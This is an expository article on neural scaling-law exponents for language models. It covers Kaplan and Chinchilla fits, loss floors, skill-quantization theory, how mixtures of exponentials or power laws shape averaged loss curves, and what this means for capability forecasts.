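# Neural Scaling-Law Exponents as Mixtures over Tasks and Data, and What This Means for Capability Forecasts

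## What a scaling exponent is and how forecasts use it

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, researchers usually find that error falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training text or the computing power. This power is called the scaling exponent. Each tenfold increase in a resource removes about the same fraction of the error that more training could still remove. Developers use the exponent to plan large training runs, and forecasters use it to estimate how good future models will be. Both treat it as a constant, but it may vary because the error is an average over many kinds of prediction, which may improve at different rates.

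### Loss, floor and exponent

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next tokens receive more probability. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over text that the model did not train on. It is measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Some authors call this loss "log-perplexity".

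No model can reach zero, since text is partly unpredictable. Several words could reasonably follow "my sister lives in", and even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among them. The loss that remains however large the scale is the floor, or irreducible loss. Whatever lies above it is the reducible loss, and a scaling law describes how that part shrinks:

L(x) = E + A x^(-a)

Here *x* is the scale, meaning the quantity being increased, which can be parameters (N), training tokens (D), training steps, or compute (C, the number of arithmetic operations in training). E is the floor, A sets how much reducible loss there is at a given scale, and *a* is the exponent. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives ln(L − E) = ln A − a ln x, so the reducible loss, L − E, is a straight line with slope −a on a log-log plot. The total loss L is not exactly straight when the formula includes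 a floor, although *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) introduces scaling laws as curves that look straight on such a plot.

Exponents that look much alike on paper buy very different amounts of progress. A tenfold increase in scale (a decade) multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-a):

| Exponent | Reducible loss left after one decade | Growth in scale that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
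| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 79% | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10-fold |

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla fits

Most later work starts from the numbers in two studies. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted power laws to the whole loss with no floor, although they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The exponents were small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, where the loss fell with nearly the same exponent as on the kind of text used in training.

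Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and let size and data vary together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E stands for the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for finite model size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This is called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model trained to test it. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, and if a developer splits a compute budget optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β).

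The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of points in one of the original figures and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting routine had stopped before it converged, and that the original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

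| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 | 1.82 |

The correction is modest but not trivial. After a 1,000-fold increase in compute, 34% of the reducible loss remains if the exponent is 0.155, and 29% remains if it is 0.178.

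The fitted exponent can also depend on how parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper allow three readings, which differ by up to 15.2%, and that choosing among them makes no significant difference to any of the five constants. The fit was much more sensitive to adding or subtracting the same number from every model's count, which moved the parameter exponent from 0.20 to 0.48 over the range tested. A constant of this kind is a large part of a small model's count and a negligible part of a large one's, so it bends the curve, and the fit has only one exponent to describe a slope that varies. Including or excluding the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that turns tokens into vectors, has a similar effect in practice.

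### Why the floor changes the exponent

The compute exponents from the two original studies differ by a factor of three, mostly because of how the researchers measured and fitted them. If the reducible loss is an exact power law, the slope of the *total* loss on log-log axes is the exponent multiplied by the reducible fraction of the loss, or a(L − E)/L, where a is the exponent, L is the total loss and E is the floor. The refitted Chinchilla values are a floor of 1.82 and a compute exponent of 0.178. With these values, half of the loss is reducible at 3.64 nats, and the slope is 0.089. At 2.43 nats a quarter is reducible, and the slope is 0.045. Fitting a straight line to such data without subtracting a floor will therefore give a number well below 0.178 that depends on which models are in the sample.

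Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tried this on the historical case. They generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla formula, restricted them to the small model sizes in Kaplan's 2020 study, excluded embedding parameters from the count, and fitted a power law with no floor. They obtained compute exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. The 2020 study had reported 0.057 for training at a fixed batch size (the 0.050 in the table comes from a later adjustment for batch size). So if the Chinchilla formula is true, Kaplan's group would have seen roughly the exponent they reported. But the exercise changes three things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of omitting the floor.

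In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against model size for six models from Pythia, an open family of language models in a range of sizes. They did this with and without a floor on the loss. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They warn that omitting it can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

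The two studies also disagreed about a separate exponent, which describes how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets and found three causes of the disagreement: how the last layer's compute was counted, how long the warmup at the start of training lasted, and optimizer settings that should vary with scale. After correcting all three, they agreed closely with Chinchilla.

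The floor can't be observed directly. Analysts estimate it in the same fit as the exponent, so an error in one distorts the other. Suppose that the reducible loss is a perfect power law above a floor of 1.82 nats, but an analyst subtracts 1.69, the older estimate. The analyst will measure 90% of the true exponent at a loss of 3.0 nats, and only 70% at 2.12 nats. The exponent appears to fall by more than a fifth, even though the data contain no mixture. A bend in a log-log plot is therefore weak evidence of a mixture unless it remains across a range of plausible floors.

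### Local exponents, components and weights

Describing such bends requires an exponent that can vary along the curve. The local exponent is the steepness of the reducible loss at one particular scale:

a_local(x) = − d ln(L(x) − E) / d ln x

For a pure power law, the local exponent equals *a* everywhere. In practice, one estimates it from the losses at two neighboring scales. If the reducible loss falls from 0.80 to 0.60 nats when scale increases tenfold, the local exponent is log10(0.80/0.60), or about 0.125.

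The average loss also splits into parts. A component is any one of these parts, whether a task, a skill, a subject domain, a cluster of similar documents or a single token, and the reported loss is a weighted sum over components:

L(x) = w_1 L_1(x) + w_2 L_2(x) + … + w_n L_n(x)

The *w*'s are the evaluation weights. They add up to one, and whoever chooses the test text sets them. They are easy to confuse with the training mix, which is the proportion of each kind of data that the model learns from. Hoffmann and colleagues list the training mix for the Chinchilla runs as 45% text from a large web collection, 30% books, 10% text from a second web collection, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. A developer could evaluate the resulting model on Wikipedia alone. OpenAI recently used a similarly narrow test when it published losses for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham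 (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the test text was a fixed sample from the company's own codebase, so all of the evaluation weight fell on that source, whatever the models had trained on. Changing the evaluation weights changes the reported curve but not the model, whereas changing the training mix produces a different model and may change any of the component losses.

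### Two claims about mixtures

Researchers make two quite different claims when they call a scaling law a mixture.

A power law may be the sum of many components that are not themselves power laws. A model might acquire each of many small skills fairly suddenly, at a scale that depends on how often the skill is useful. No single skill would follow a power law, but with the right distribution of frequencies, the average over all of them would (the next section gives a short proof). According to Barkeshli and colleagues, the loss follows a power law if a model has to learn a discrete set of tasks whose weights follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) describe this family of ideas as the mainstream view, but they reject it and argue that general features of the architecture fix the exponents at one third for data and one sixth for compute.

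The other claim is that total loss may be a sum of many power laws with different exponents. For example, loss on code might fall with an exponent of 0.3 and loss on news with an exponent of 0.1. The total is then not a power law, because its local exponent drifts downward as the faster-falling components run out of reducible loss.

The two claims need separate evidence. A skill that appears abruptly at some scale supports the first, and a steady difference in slope between code and news supports the second. Both could hold at once, at different levels, since the losses on code and news might each be a sum over many abruptly learned skills that produces a power law, with a different exponent for each. But the claims have nearly opposite implications for forecasts. If the first is right, it explains the straight line, which should continue as long as ever rarer skills keep following the same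 distribution. The second gives a reason to expect the line to bend.

### From compute to loss to capability

Forecasters typically start by estimating how much compute will be used to train future models. They then use a fitted scaling law to predict loss from compute, and convert that loss into some measure of what the models can do.

According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), the leading companies rely almost exclusively on power laws in compute alone to project their largest runs. A developer usually trains a series of small models at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, fits E, A and *a*, and extends the curve to predict the loss of the large run. This assumes that the exponent fitted to the small runs still holds for the large one, and a mixture of different exponents would undermine that assumption.

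Extrapolation does fail, though not always for that reason. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits a full dataset well, but predicts poorly when fitted only to the runs that used less compute and extended across a fifty-fold gap in compute. Videau and colleagues used the formula to predict runs well beyond their own grid of 134 models and measured an average error of 5.2% of the total loss. With a loss of 2.4 and a floor of 1.8, that would be about a fifth of the reducible loss. Adding one exponent that lets model size and data interact cut the error to 0.7%, but the same change hardly helped on a second grid (2.5% against 2.3%). At least some of the failures therefore come from how the formula combines N and D, and a forecaster should rule that out before attributing an error to a mixture.

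Some forecasts plot loss against calendar time instead of compute. Cotra and colleagues fit OpenAI's series this way and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. These yearly rates are not scaling exponents, because they combine the growth of compute with better algorithms and data. They can jump even when the exponent doesn't change.

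The conversion from loss to capability is less exact. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The mixture of tasks and data also affects the conversion, because a mathematics benchmark depends heavily on a few components that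 may carry very little weight in the average loss.

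## How many step-like or exponential processes add up to a power law

A short proof shows that steps or exponential decays can add up to a power law. Whether they do depends more on the proportions in which the components occur than on their number or the range of scales they cover. The proof also gives the exponent and lets us work out how the power law ends.

### Skills that a model learns one at a time

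Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills, such as recalling a certain fact or adding two numbers. A model either has a skill or lacks it. Each prediction depends on at most one skill, and the k-th most useful skill matters for a fraction p_k of all predictions:

p_k = k^(-(a+1)) / Z

Here *a* is a positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. Frequencies that fall as a power of rank follow Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in text. If the model has the skill that a prediction needs, its loss on that prediction is the floor, E. Otherwise the loss is higher by a fixed amount h.

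A well-trained model should learn the most useful skills first. Once it has n of them, the reducible loss comes entirely from predictions that need a skill further down the list:

L_n − E = h (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (h/Z) ∫ k^(-(a+1)) dk = (h/aZ) n^(-a)

When n is large, the integral from n to infinity closely approximates the sum. So the reducible loss falls as n^(-a), although the loss on any single prediction falls in one step. With a = 0.34, for example, halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many skills.

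Turning this into a scaling law requires an assumption about how many skills a model can learn with a given amount of a resource. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(-a).

For data, they assume that the model learns a skill once the training text contains some threshold number of examples that use it, say τ. In D examples, skill n comes up about D·p_n times. Setting D·p_n = τ gives the last skill that the model can learn:

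n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(a+1)), so L − E ∝ D^(-a/(a+1))

The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new skill is rarer than the one before and takes more text to reach the threshold. With *a* = 0.34, halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times the parameters but about 15 times the data. Training steps have the same exponent as data if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

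The same argument gives an exponent for compute. If a developer provides just enough parameters and data for n skills, N grows as n and D as n^(a+1), so compute, which is roughly 6ND, grows as n^(a+2). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(-a/(a+2)). For a = 0.34, this exponent is 0.145, not far from the 0.155 of the original Chinchilla fit.

The link between the parameter and data exponents does less well against the published fits:

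| Fit | Measured parameter exponent | Data exponent implied by a/(a+1) | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

In two of the three fits the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which can't happen under these assumptions. The idea of steps could still hold, because the assumption that all skills are the same size is easy to drop. If rarer skills need more parameters, with skill k taking a number proportional to k^g, then N grows as n^(1+g) and the parameter exponent drops to a/(1+g). Any g larger than a makes the data exponent the larger of the two, as in those fits. But g adds a free number to the theory, which then no longer predicts one exponent from the other.

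The power law depends less on the assumption that every skill brings the same gain. Michaud and colleagues tried several alternatives, and each produced a power law, though some were only approximate, with a small logarithmic correction.

Michaud and colleagues also built an artificial dataset to check that real networks behave this way. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was switched on, followed by 100 other bits. The control bit that was on selected one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits of the 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks followed Zipf's law with *a* = 0.4, so the theory predicts an exponent of 0.4 in parameters and 0.29 in data. They varied the width of a network with one hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons and, separately, the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

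The average loss fell as a power law in both cases, though more noisily in parameters. Below a certain scale the network did badly on any single subtask, and above that scale it did well. It learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The researchers had built the power law into the data, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work. Testing whether ordinary text has this structure requires looking for skills in real language models.

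In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the equations of training instead of a list of skills, and find that many abrupt learning events can combine into a power law in the number of training steps.

### How steps become exponentials

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, obtained the same data exponent from what may be the simplest possible learner. Each example has one feature, drawn at random, and feature i has probability θ_i. The learner memorizes the right answer for every feature that it has met and gets every new feature wrong. After n examples it has still not met feature i with probability (1 − θ_i)^n, so its expected error is

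error(n) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n ≈ Σ θ_i e^(-θ_i n)

In any one training run, the error on a feature drops to zero in a single step when the feature first appears. Averaging over random training sets turns this step into an exponential decay whose rate is the feature's frequency. After n training examples, most of the remaining error comes from features with a frequency near 1/n, because more common features have already appeared and much rarer ones hardly ever come up. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the i-th most common feature having a frequency proportional to i^(-(a+1)), the error falls as n^(-a/(a+1)).

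Other frequency distributions give other curves. If there are m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, as e^(-n/m). If frequency falls exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, which is a power law, but its exponent of 1 is far larger than those measured for language models. Hutter notes that a learner with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically has an exponent of 1/2 or 1. Exponents below 1/2 therefore suggest data so varied that no finite model can capture all of it.

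Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, traces the same formula to earlier studies of how people gain experience in debugging, assembly and repair work, where "features" are the situations a worker may meet. Novikov also says the main weakness of such models is that they leave out generalization and the transfer of skill. In these models, mastering one situation doesn't help the learner with a similar one, whereas it presumably helps a language model a good deal.

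Steps can also come from tasks that require some understanding of structure, not just memorization. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with artificial data generated by several levels of hidden rules. The error on this data follows a single S-shaped curve, and the amount of training data at which it drops grows exponentially with the number of levels. Such a task could be one component of a mixture, just as a memorized fact could.

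### What the mix of rates must look like

The result for exponentials is more general. Suppose that the reducible loss is a sum of decays e^(-rx), where x is the scale and r is the rate of one component. Let w(r) be the density of weight at rate r, meaning how much of the initial loss belongs to components with rates near r. The key identity is

x^(-b) = (1/Γ(b)) ∫ r^(b-1) e^(-rx) dr

with the integral running from zero to infinity. To prove it, substitute u = rx. The integral becomes x^(-b) ∫ u^(b-1) e^(-u) du, and the remaining integral is the definition of the gamma function Γ(b), a constant. A power law with exponent b is therefore a sum of exponentials whose weights follow r^(b-1).

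Only the slow components need to follow this rule, because by the time the scale reaches x, every component with a rate well above 1/x has practically vanished. So if w(r) is close to C·r^(b-1) for small r, the total approaches C·Γ(b)·x^(-b) as x grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for mixtures of success rates. It also proves the converse, that if the total falls as x^(-b), the density near zero must follow r^(b-1), under mild regularity conditions.

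Hutter's result is a special case. When frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of features with a frequency near r is proportional to r^(-1/(a+1) − 1). Each has weight r, so w(r) is proportional to r^(-1/(a+1)). Matching this to r^(b-1) gives b = a/(a+1), the data exponent derived above for skills. The total also has an exact form when the rates follow a gamma distribution, which is either bell-like or steadily falling. Novikov gives the total as (1 + sx)^(-b), where b is the distribution's shape parameter and s is its scale. This curve bends at first and then straightens into a power law.

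The table illustrates the conditions with four components, which have rates 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and weights 1, 0.316, 0.1 and 0.0316. Each weight is the square root of its rate, which is a coarse version of the rule for b = 0.5. The table compares the total with two alternatives. One continues the series forever with slower and slower components, and the other keeps the four rates but gives each component a weight of 1.

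| Scale x | Four components | Local exponent over the next decade | Series continued forever | Four components, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.52 | 0.799 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.56 | 0.253 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.75 | 0.080 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 3.9 | 0.025 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000014 | | 0.008 | 0.00005 |

Four components are enough to keep the slope nearly constant over two decades of x. By x = 1,000 only the slowest component is left, and from then on the total decays exponentially. Hutter makes the same point in general terms, that with finitely many rates the slowest must eventually take over. The infinite series keeps a slope of 0.5 from each row to the next and stays within about 4% of a true power law between rows.

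The collapse is in the *reducible* loss, so a plot of total loss would show the curve reaching its floor and flattening. For a forecaster, this means improvement ends sooner than the power law implied.

Equal weights also fail to produce a power law. These components cover the same thousandfold range of rates, but the total drops by almost exactly 1 with each tenfold increase in x until the slowest component dominates. The total is therefore a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of x, but it curves on log-log axes, where the local exponent rises from 0.16 to 0.25 to 0.54. Schaeffer and colleagues analyze the continuous version, in which every decade of rates between two limits has the same weight, and find that the total eventually decays exponentially. Enormous differences in the difficulty or frequency of skills are therefore not enough to produce a power law, because the skills'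 weights must also follow a power law toward the slow end.

### A good fit gives no warning of the end

In the example, the local exponent rises from 0.52 to 0.75 before the collapse. Seeing this rise in a real loss curve requires knowing the floor, but the floor is normally estimated in the same fit as the exponent.

Suppose an analyst fits a power law plus an unknown floor to the first three totals in the table, at x = 1, 10 and 100. The fitted curve passes through all three points, with an exponent of 0.50 and a floor 0.015 below the real one. At x = 1,000 it predicts a loss 0.011 above the real floor, against a true value of 0.012, which most forecasters would count as a success. At x = 10,000 it predicts a loss 0.007 below the real floor, which no model can reach.

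Suppose the model learns each skill in a single step and the list of skills ends at number K. If we approximate the sum over skills by an integral, the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to n^(-a) − K^(-a). The second term is constant, so the fitted floor absorbs it exactly. The loss above that floor follows a power law with the correct exponent until the model learns the last skill, and then the loss stops falling. A long straight line with a fitted floor is therefore weak evidence that many slower components remain.

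### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

Researchers can't directly measure the rate of every component in pretraining, but they can in a simpler setting, which gives the cleanest demonstration of the theorem. Instead of training a larger model, they let a fixed model attempt the same problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The scale x is now the number of attempts.

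Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed data in which seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on a single attempt, all x attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^x, or about e^(-p_i x) when p_i is small. This probability must therefore fall exponentially with x, at a rate set by the problem's difficulty, and the data confirmed this for each problem.

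When earlier researchers plotted the negative logarithm of the mean success rate over all problems, however, it fell as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity is close to the failure rate once most problems are solved. The exponent rose steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. According to the fitted curves, the largest model solves about 1.6% of the problems on one attempt and 87% within 10,000.

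By the theorem, this requires the share of problems with a success rate below p to shrink as p^b when p gets small. For the largest model, the share with success rates below one in 10,000 should be about 43% of the share below one in 1,000, and each further tenfold drop in p should reduce the share by the same factor. The measured success rates fit a distribution with this kind of tail. A small fraction of very hard problems keeps the average failure rate high long after the model has solved the typical problem.

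The theorem holds for large x, and the smallest model had probably not reached that range. Its fitted curve puts average success at 26% after 10,000 attempts, which is too low for the negative logarithm to approximate the failure rate. A set of 128 problems is also a finite mixture, like the four components in the table. With enough further attempts, the hardest solvable problem would dominate and the curve would turn exponential, while any problem that the model can never solve would leave a floor. The result also may not carry over from repeated attempts to training. If attempts are independent, the failure rate on each problem must fall exponentially, but nothing guarantees this for a skill that a model acquires as it grows.

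Knowing the components can improve a forecast of the average. Researchers usually estimate b by fitting a straight line to the averaged curve on log-log axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success counts on individual problems and compute the averaged curve from it. Some problems have no successes in n attempts because their success rates are below 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues can't tell how hard each of these problems is, but they can count them, and they choose a distribution that puts the same share of problems below 1/n.

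On the full mathematics data, the two methods gave similar exponents. To see which needs less data, the researchers generated artificial results with a known exponent and gave both methods only part of them. The distributional method's relative error was about ten times smaller, and it matched the other method's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. The size of this advantage on real problems is less certain because nobody knows the true exponent there.

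Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why difficulty would follow a power law. One is that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and the other is that researchers are more likely to write about a result if it looks like a power law. If the designers' choices are a large part of the explanation, the exponent depends on the benchmark as much as on the model, and a different selection of problems would change it.

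### The averaging debate in psychology

Psychologists argued about the same effect well before large language models existed. They long accepted a "power law of practice", in which the time people need for a task falls as a power of the number of times they have done it, and many also described forgetting with a power law. These curves usually came from averages over many people.

In 1997, R. B. Anderson and Tweney objected that averaging exponential curves can produce data that a power function fits better than an exponential does. Anderson (1999), by a different Anderson, lists this among several doubts about the power laws. Heathcote and Mewhort raised another in 1995, noting that most of the published fits had left out the intercept, the level at which performance stops improving. Omitting it is like fitting a loss curve without a floor, and including it might favor the exponential.

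Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort published the main test for practice in 2000. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that they examined 40 data sets, covering 475 people in 24 experiments, and that the exponential described more than 80% of the individual cases better than the power function did. Averaging biased the result toward the power function.

The forgetting study, which deals with the sense of balance, found the same pattern in its own measurements. In separate fits to each person, the power function's error was on average 31% greater than the exponential's. In a single fit to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible. Both analyses used the same data, so pooling alone removed the evidence against the power law.

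Many researchers concluded that the power law of practice was an artifact. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) describe it as one in *Refining the Law of Practice*, and they also question the plain exponential. Both functions imply that people improve fastest at the very start, but some people clearly don't learn that way. The results favored a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the paper's experimental settings.

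Individual learning curves can also contain breaks that an average over thousands of people would smooth away. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements in each. Several power laws joined end to end described the curves significantly better than a single one, even after correcting for the extra complexity. Performance typically dipped briefly at a join and then rose above its earlier level, perhaps because the person had switched strategies.

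It is still unclear whether individual people's forgetting follows a power law or whether the power law comes from averaging across people. *Between the lines*, a study of how people remember a story, found that the power function accounted for more of the variance in both individual and grouped data, although it had few time points for each person. Even a power law in one person could come from a mixture. Sikström proposed that each person holds several memory traces that decay exponentially at different speeds, so the averaging happens within the person. Splitting an average once, in this case into individuals, may therefore not be enough to reach its basic components.

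Novikov concludes more generally that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur and provides little information about the learner. Differences between learners, between the frequencies of situations and between the directions in which an optimizer makes progress can all produce curves that are practically impossible to tell apart. A power law in a language model's average loss could likewise come from components that are steps, exponentials or power laws themselves, so researchers have to measure the components to find out which.

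It is fair to call a mistaken inference from the averaged curve to individuals an "artifact", but the curve still describes the average correctly. A forecaster can extend it to predict average loss, at the risk that the slow components run out, but can't use it to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, because the skill may arrive in a single step at a scale that can't be identified from the average.

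## What happens when power laws with different exponents are added

If each component is itself a power law with its own exponent, the log-log curve of the total bends in one direction only, and an analyst can easily mistake the bend for a floor. Measured exponents do differ between subjects (a later section gives the numbers).

### An average and a variance

Write the reducible loss as a sum over components:

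R(x) = c_1 x^(-a_1) + c_2 x^(-a_2) + … + c_n x^(-a_n)

Here a_i is the exponent of component i, and the positive number c_i is what it contributes at x = 1, with its evaluation weight included. Its loss share is the fraction of the reducible loss that it contributes at scale x:

s_i(x) = c_i x^(-a_i) / R(x)

As ln x grows, component i shrinks at the relative rate a_i. The total therefore shrinks at the average of these rates, with the loss shares as weights:

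a_local(x) = Σ s_i a_i

The shares also change. A component that shrinks faster than the average loses share, and one that shrinks more slowly gains it, so ds_i/d ln x = −s_i (a_i − a_local). Multiplying by a_i and summing gives

d a_local / d ln x = −Σ s_i a_i (a_i − a_local) = −Σ s_i (a_i − a_local)^2

The last step works because the deviations from an average, weighted by share, add up to zero. The right-hand side is minus the variance of the exponents, weighted by loss share, so it is zero only if all the exponents are equal. A sum of power laws with different exponents is therefore never exactly a power law, and its log-log curve flattens as scale increases.

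The log-log curve of the sum flattens because the components with larger exponents shrink faster, leaving the slower ones to make up more of what remains. The same effect appears in survival analysis, where frailer patients tend to die first and the death rate among the rest falls. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, identifies the curvature of a log-log error curve with the variance of this frailty. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, derives both formulas for a quantity that grows with scale, the effort needed to keep safety failures below a fixed rate.

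The variance formula also limits how fast the curve can bend, and only a wide spread of exponents has a visible effect. If all the exponents lie in a range of width w, their variance is at most w²/4, so the local exponent falls by at most 0.58w² per decade. For exponents between 0.05 and 0.25, the limit is 0.023 per decade. For exponents between 0.15 and 0.20, it is 0.0014, which is too small to measure in practice. A formula given in Canale puts the 95% margin on the fitted exponent at about ±0.009 when five model sizes cover two decades and the losses scatter by 1% around a straight line.

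### The smallest exponent dominates in the end

The table combines a slow component with exponent 0.05 and a fast one with exponent 0.25, each contributing 1 nat at x = 1, with no floor. In the last column, the slow component's evaluation weight relative to the fast one's is a tenth as large.

| Scale x | Total loss | Share of the slow component | Local exponent | Local exponent, slow component at a tenth of the weight |
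|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 50% | 0.150 | 0.232 |
| 10^3 | 0.886 | 80% | 0.090 | 0.193 |
| 10^6 | 0.533 | 94% | 0.062 | 0.127 |
| 10^9 | 0.360 | 98% | 0.053 | 0.077 |

Both local exponents head for 0.05. The ratio of the slow component to the fast one grows as x^0.2, without limit, so no choice of positive evaluation weights can stop the slow component from taking over. The weights do decide when that happens. Two components are equal at the scale

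x* = (c_2/c_1)^(1/(a_2 − a_1))

where a_2 is the larger exponent. With a gap of 0.2 between the exponents, cutting the slow component's relative weight to a tenth delays the crossover by a factor of 100,000. With a gap of 0.05 it would delay it by a factor of 10^20. The choice of test text thus has no effect on the limit but can easily decide which exponent anyone will observe. A weight of exactly zero is a special case, because a slow component that the test text leaves out never shows up in the curve at all.

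*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) models the loss from limited training data as a sum over domains. Domain k contributes c_k (w_k D)^(-β_k), where D is the total number of training tokens and w_k is the fraction from that domain. The fast-learning domains saturate early, and the slow ones account for most of this loss at large scale. If the training mix stays fixed as D grows, it affects only the coefficients of the power laws, not their exponents. The formula assumes that domains neither help one another nor compete for the model's capacity, an assumption discussed in a later section.

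Uncertainty about a single exponent has the same effect as a mixture. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) shows that if the exponent of a probability distribution's power-law tail could take several values, the averaged distribution ends up with the lowest of them, not their mean. Similarly, a forecaster who gives equal odds to exponents of 0.05 and 0.25 and averages the two predicted losses gets half the total in the table. That average forecast flattens even if the real curve is a perfect power law.

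### The redundancy-laws experiment

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, report an experiment in which the slower of two data domains sets the exponent. They study kernel regression, which fits a target function by combining a fixed set of features. Data typically vary a lot along a few directions in the space of features and very little along many others. A tail index β describes how quickly the variation dies off from one direction to the next, and a smaller β means that it dies off more slowly. The error of a well-tuned learner falls with the number of examples as a power law, with exponent

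α = 2s / (2s + 1/β)

where s measures how smooth the target function is. Bi and Calhoun combined a domain with β = 1.3 and one with β = 2.5, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They say that the resulting learning curve follows the prediction for β = 1.3.

This is weak support for the rule, because the paper shows only one curve and reports neither its fitted slope nor the value of s. If s was 0.5, as in another of the paper's experiments, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.57 for β = 1.3, 0.71 for β = 2.5 and 0.64 for the weighted average of the two indices. These values are close enough that choosing between them would require a measured slope. The setup as printed also contains an error. It has the i-th eigenvalue (the variation along direction i) falling as i^(-1/β), which would make the domain with β = 2.5 the slower one, whereas the results require i^(-β).

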